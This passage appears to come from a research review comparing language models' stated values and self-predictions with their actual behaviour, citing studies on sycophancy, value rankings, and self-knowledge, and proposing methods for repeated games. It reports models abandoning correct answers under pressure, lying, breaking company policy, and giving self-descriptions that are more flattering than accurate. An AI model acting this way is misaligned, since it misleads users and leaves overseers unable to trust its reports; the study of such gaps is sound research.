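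The negative figures for implicit bias also show a gap between what models say and what they do. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret them to mean that models give more stereotyped answers when they state a stronger intention to avoid bias, as people sometimes do when they try to suppress a prejudice. Their own check doesn't support this interpretation, because the correlation there is slightly positive, at 0.16. A simpler explanation is that the models endorse unbiased judgment over quick intuition but give stereotyped answers regardless. A change of context can't explain the contradiction, because it appears even when the model can still see its own answers.

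Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different personas to see whether a stable identity would restore the lost links between their answers and their behaviour. The personas made the answers more consistent between conversations but didn't make behaviour match them better. The correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

### Permission to say "it depends"

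A question can also distort an answer by limiting the choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama-3.1-405B's stated and revealed values agreed far better when it could answer "Equal" or "Depends" to the abstract questions. But for many models, the agreement disappeared when the dilemmas also allowed these answers. Both results could have arisen because the researchers dropped neutral answers before ranking the values.

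The abstract questions compare 16 values in pairs, and a value's rank depends on the share of decisive comparisons it wins, meaning those where the model has a clear preference. Suppose a model clearly prefers honesty to five of the other 15 values and has no real preference in the remaining ten comparisons. If it has to choose, it settles those ten ties by habit or by some detail of the wording. Honesty might win three of them, for 8 wins out of 15, or 53%. Suppose privacy clearly beats three values, clearly loses to three, and wins seven of its nine ties, for 10 out of 15, or 67%. Privacy then ranks above honesty only because of the ties. Without them, honesty wins 5 out of 5 and privacy 3 out of 6, so honesty ranks higher, in line with the model's clear preferences.

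Dropping neutral answers makes a ranking unreliable when few decisive answers remain. If values are ranked by win rate, one with a single win and no losses ranks above one with 40 wins and 5 losses. For the dilemmas, the researchers used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and counted each choice as a win for the values behind it. If a model answers "Depends" to nearly all 3,000 dilemmas, a handful of choices determines the whole order. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values have a rank correlation of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√15, or about 0.26. Mildly negative correlations are therefore to be expected from rankings that contain little information.

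The dropped answers may have been consistent. If a model answers "it depends" when asked about privacy and security in general, and again when a dilemma sets them against each other, it has given the same answer twice. The correlation excludes both answers and measures agreement only among the remaining preferences, so a value near zero is weak evidence that a model contradicts itself.

Some of Llama's improvement may come from the new question templates, which could have made the ranking more reliable by themselves. The forced-choice baseline reproduced an earlier study's protocol, whose questions varied more in wording, while the version with neutral options used five carefully matched templates. Still, the choice of protocol affected which models looked consistent. When neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract questions, more capable models tended to have higher correlations (0.58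 across 16 models). This relationship was absent when every answer was forced.

The researchers also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and told it to always follow the higher-ranked value. This often made the model's choices fit the ranking less well, and consistently did so for the Claude models. So a model's choices don't automatically follow a statement it can see. Applying a ranking of 16 values to a complicated dilemma is probably much harder than sticking to an opinion after a few questions about independence.

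*Alignment Revisited* compared only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions, although the prompts asked for a definite answer. On the questions about reciprocity, which come closest to the prisoner's dilemma, the probability of following a principle differed between the general question and the concrete cases by 0.62 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.29 for Gemini.

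But some of these deviations aren't contradictions. On another topic, GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one life to save five but would not have a car swerve into two people to save five. The study counts this as a departure from the stated principle, although approving of the first trade doesn't commit anyone to the second.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general

A model may describe itself accurately without drawing on any knowledge of itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had nine models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, on topics including sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning.

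For sycophancy, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which earns no credit because it doesn't show in which subjects the model is more likely to give in.

They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' predictions about themselves matched the behaviour of the model under test. The table gives the average correlations with that model's behaviour.

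| Information given | Model's prediction about itself | Its prediction about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but the model's predictions about itself still fitted its behaviour no better than its predictions about AI agents in general. The 0.35 in the last column somewhat overstates how well the other models predict, because averaging several predictions removes noise that a single prediction contains. A fairer comparison tests each model's predictions against one model at a time. These predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of others, so models predicted themselves barely better than they predicted each other.

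This wasn't because all the models behaved alike. The models mostly had difficulty with the same exam subjects, but in the tasks about company policy nearly all of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Each model's predictions about itself could have captured these differences, but mostly didn't. The predictions did contain a little information that the other models' behaviour didn't, though it might have come from reading the questions well.

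When given the exact questions, the model reads nearly the same text to predict its behaviour as it does when it acts. The typical correlation was still only 27% of what measurement noise would have allowed. For the longer tasks, the model saw only the opening situation and had to guess the rest, which may explain some of the shortfall. Predicting a rate is also a different task from answering the question. But for the single-turn tests, the result is good evidence that much of the gap remains when the wording is matched.

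Models' behaviour in similar scenarios was a poor guide as well. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured how the tested models behaved in them. The correlation with behaviour in the original tests was only 0.14. Since even observed behaviour was such a weak predictor, the models' poor self-reports can't be entirely due to a lack of self-knowledge. Their behaviour evidently depends on details that a general description leaves out.

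Asking in the first person did consistently lower the models' predictions of harmful behaviour. The predictions were 15 percentage points lower for the models themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when the models saw the exact questions. The word "you" is therefore part of the framing too, and it makes the models' descriptions of their own behaviour more flattering but no more accurate.

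Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro over the smaller models, though their data can't rule out a modest one. They also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some of the models' predictions but also changed the behaviour itself, so a model partly learned to describe how it used to act.

These results look much worse than the 0.53 that Kocielnik and colleagues found for honesty in separate conversations, but that study tested whether a model acts on the policies it endorses, while Blandfort and Pawar tested whether it knows in which situations it will misbehave. A model might do well on the first test and badly on the second. Kocielnik and colleagues also didn't ask about AI in general, so even the link they found for honesty may reflect knowledge that the models share.

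### Applying this to games

None of these tasks involves repeated play against an opponent. No partner retaliates when a model turns over a card or gives advice, but in a repeated game one defection can change every later round. Even a model that states its own rule exactly could mispredict its cooperation rate, because the rate also depends on what its partner does. Asking for its move after each possible outcome of the previous round avoids this problem, because the question specifies what the partner did. Such questions are also about as specific as possible, so they should predict play better than items about fairness or returning favours.

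In a repeated game, "it depends" is often the correct answer to whether a model would cooperate. A model that plays tit-for-tat, for example, copies the other player's last move. If a researcher forces it to choose between "I would cooperate" and "I would defect", its answer leaves out this dependence on the other player. Dropping neutral answers would be worse, because it would remove the models with conditional strategies and keep the ones that always make the same move.

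The interview should also take place in a separate conversation. A model that has just said it would forgive a defection may forgive one because it said so, just as the models became independent after being asked about independence. The interview would then hide a gap between stated and played strategies that reappears when the model plays without it. Announcements to a partner don't need to be kept separate, because a model would normally see them when it moves.

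The correlations can't be compared with matched gaps. If a model states cooperation rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 against three opponents and plays at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the correlation is perfect, but the gap is 0.40 each time. If it states 0.5 against all three and plays at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, there is no correlation, even though the gaps are at most 0.05.

The comparison with other models' answers would be easy to repeat with games. Tit-for-tat is so well known that many models might name it when asked for a strategy. A model that then played it would have described itself correctly, but perhaps only by repeating common advice. A researcher could test this by checking whether a model's moves fit its own stated strategy better than the strategies other models state. The test would be most useful in situations where models differ, as those tested by Pal and colleagues did in the round after exploiting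 a cooperative partner.
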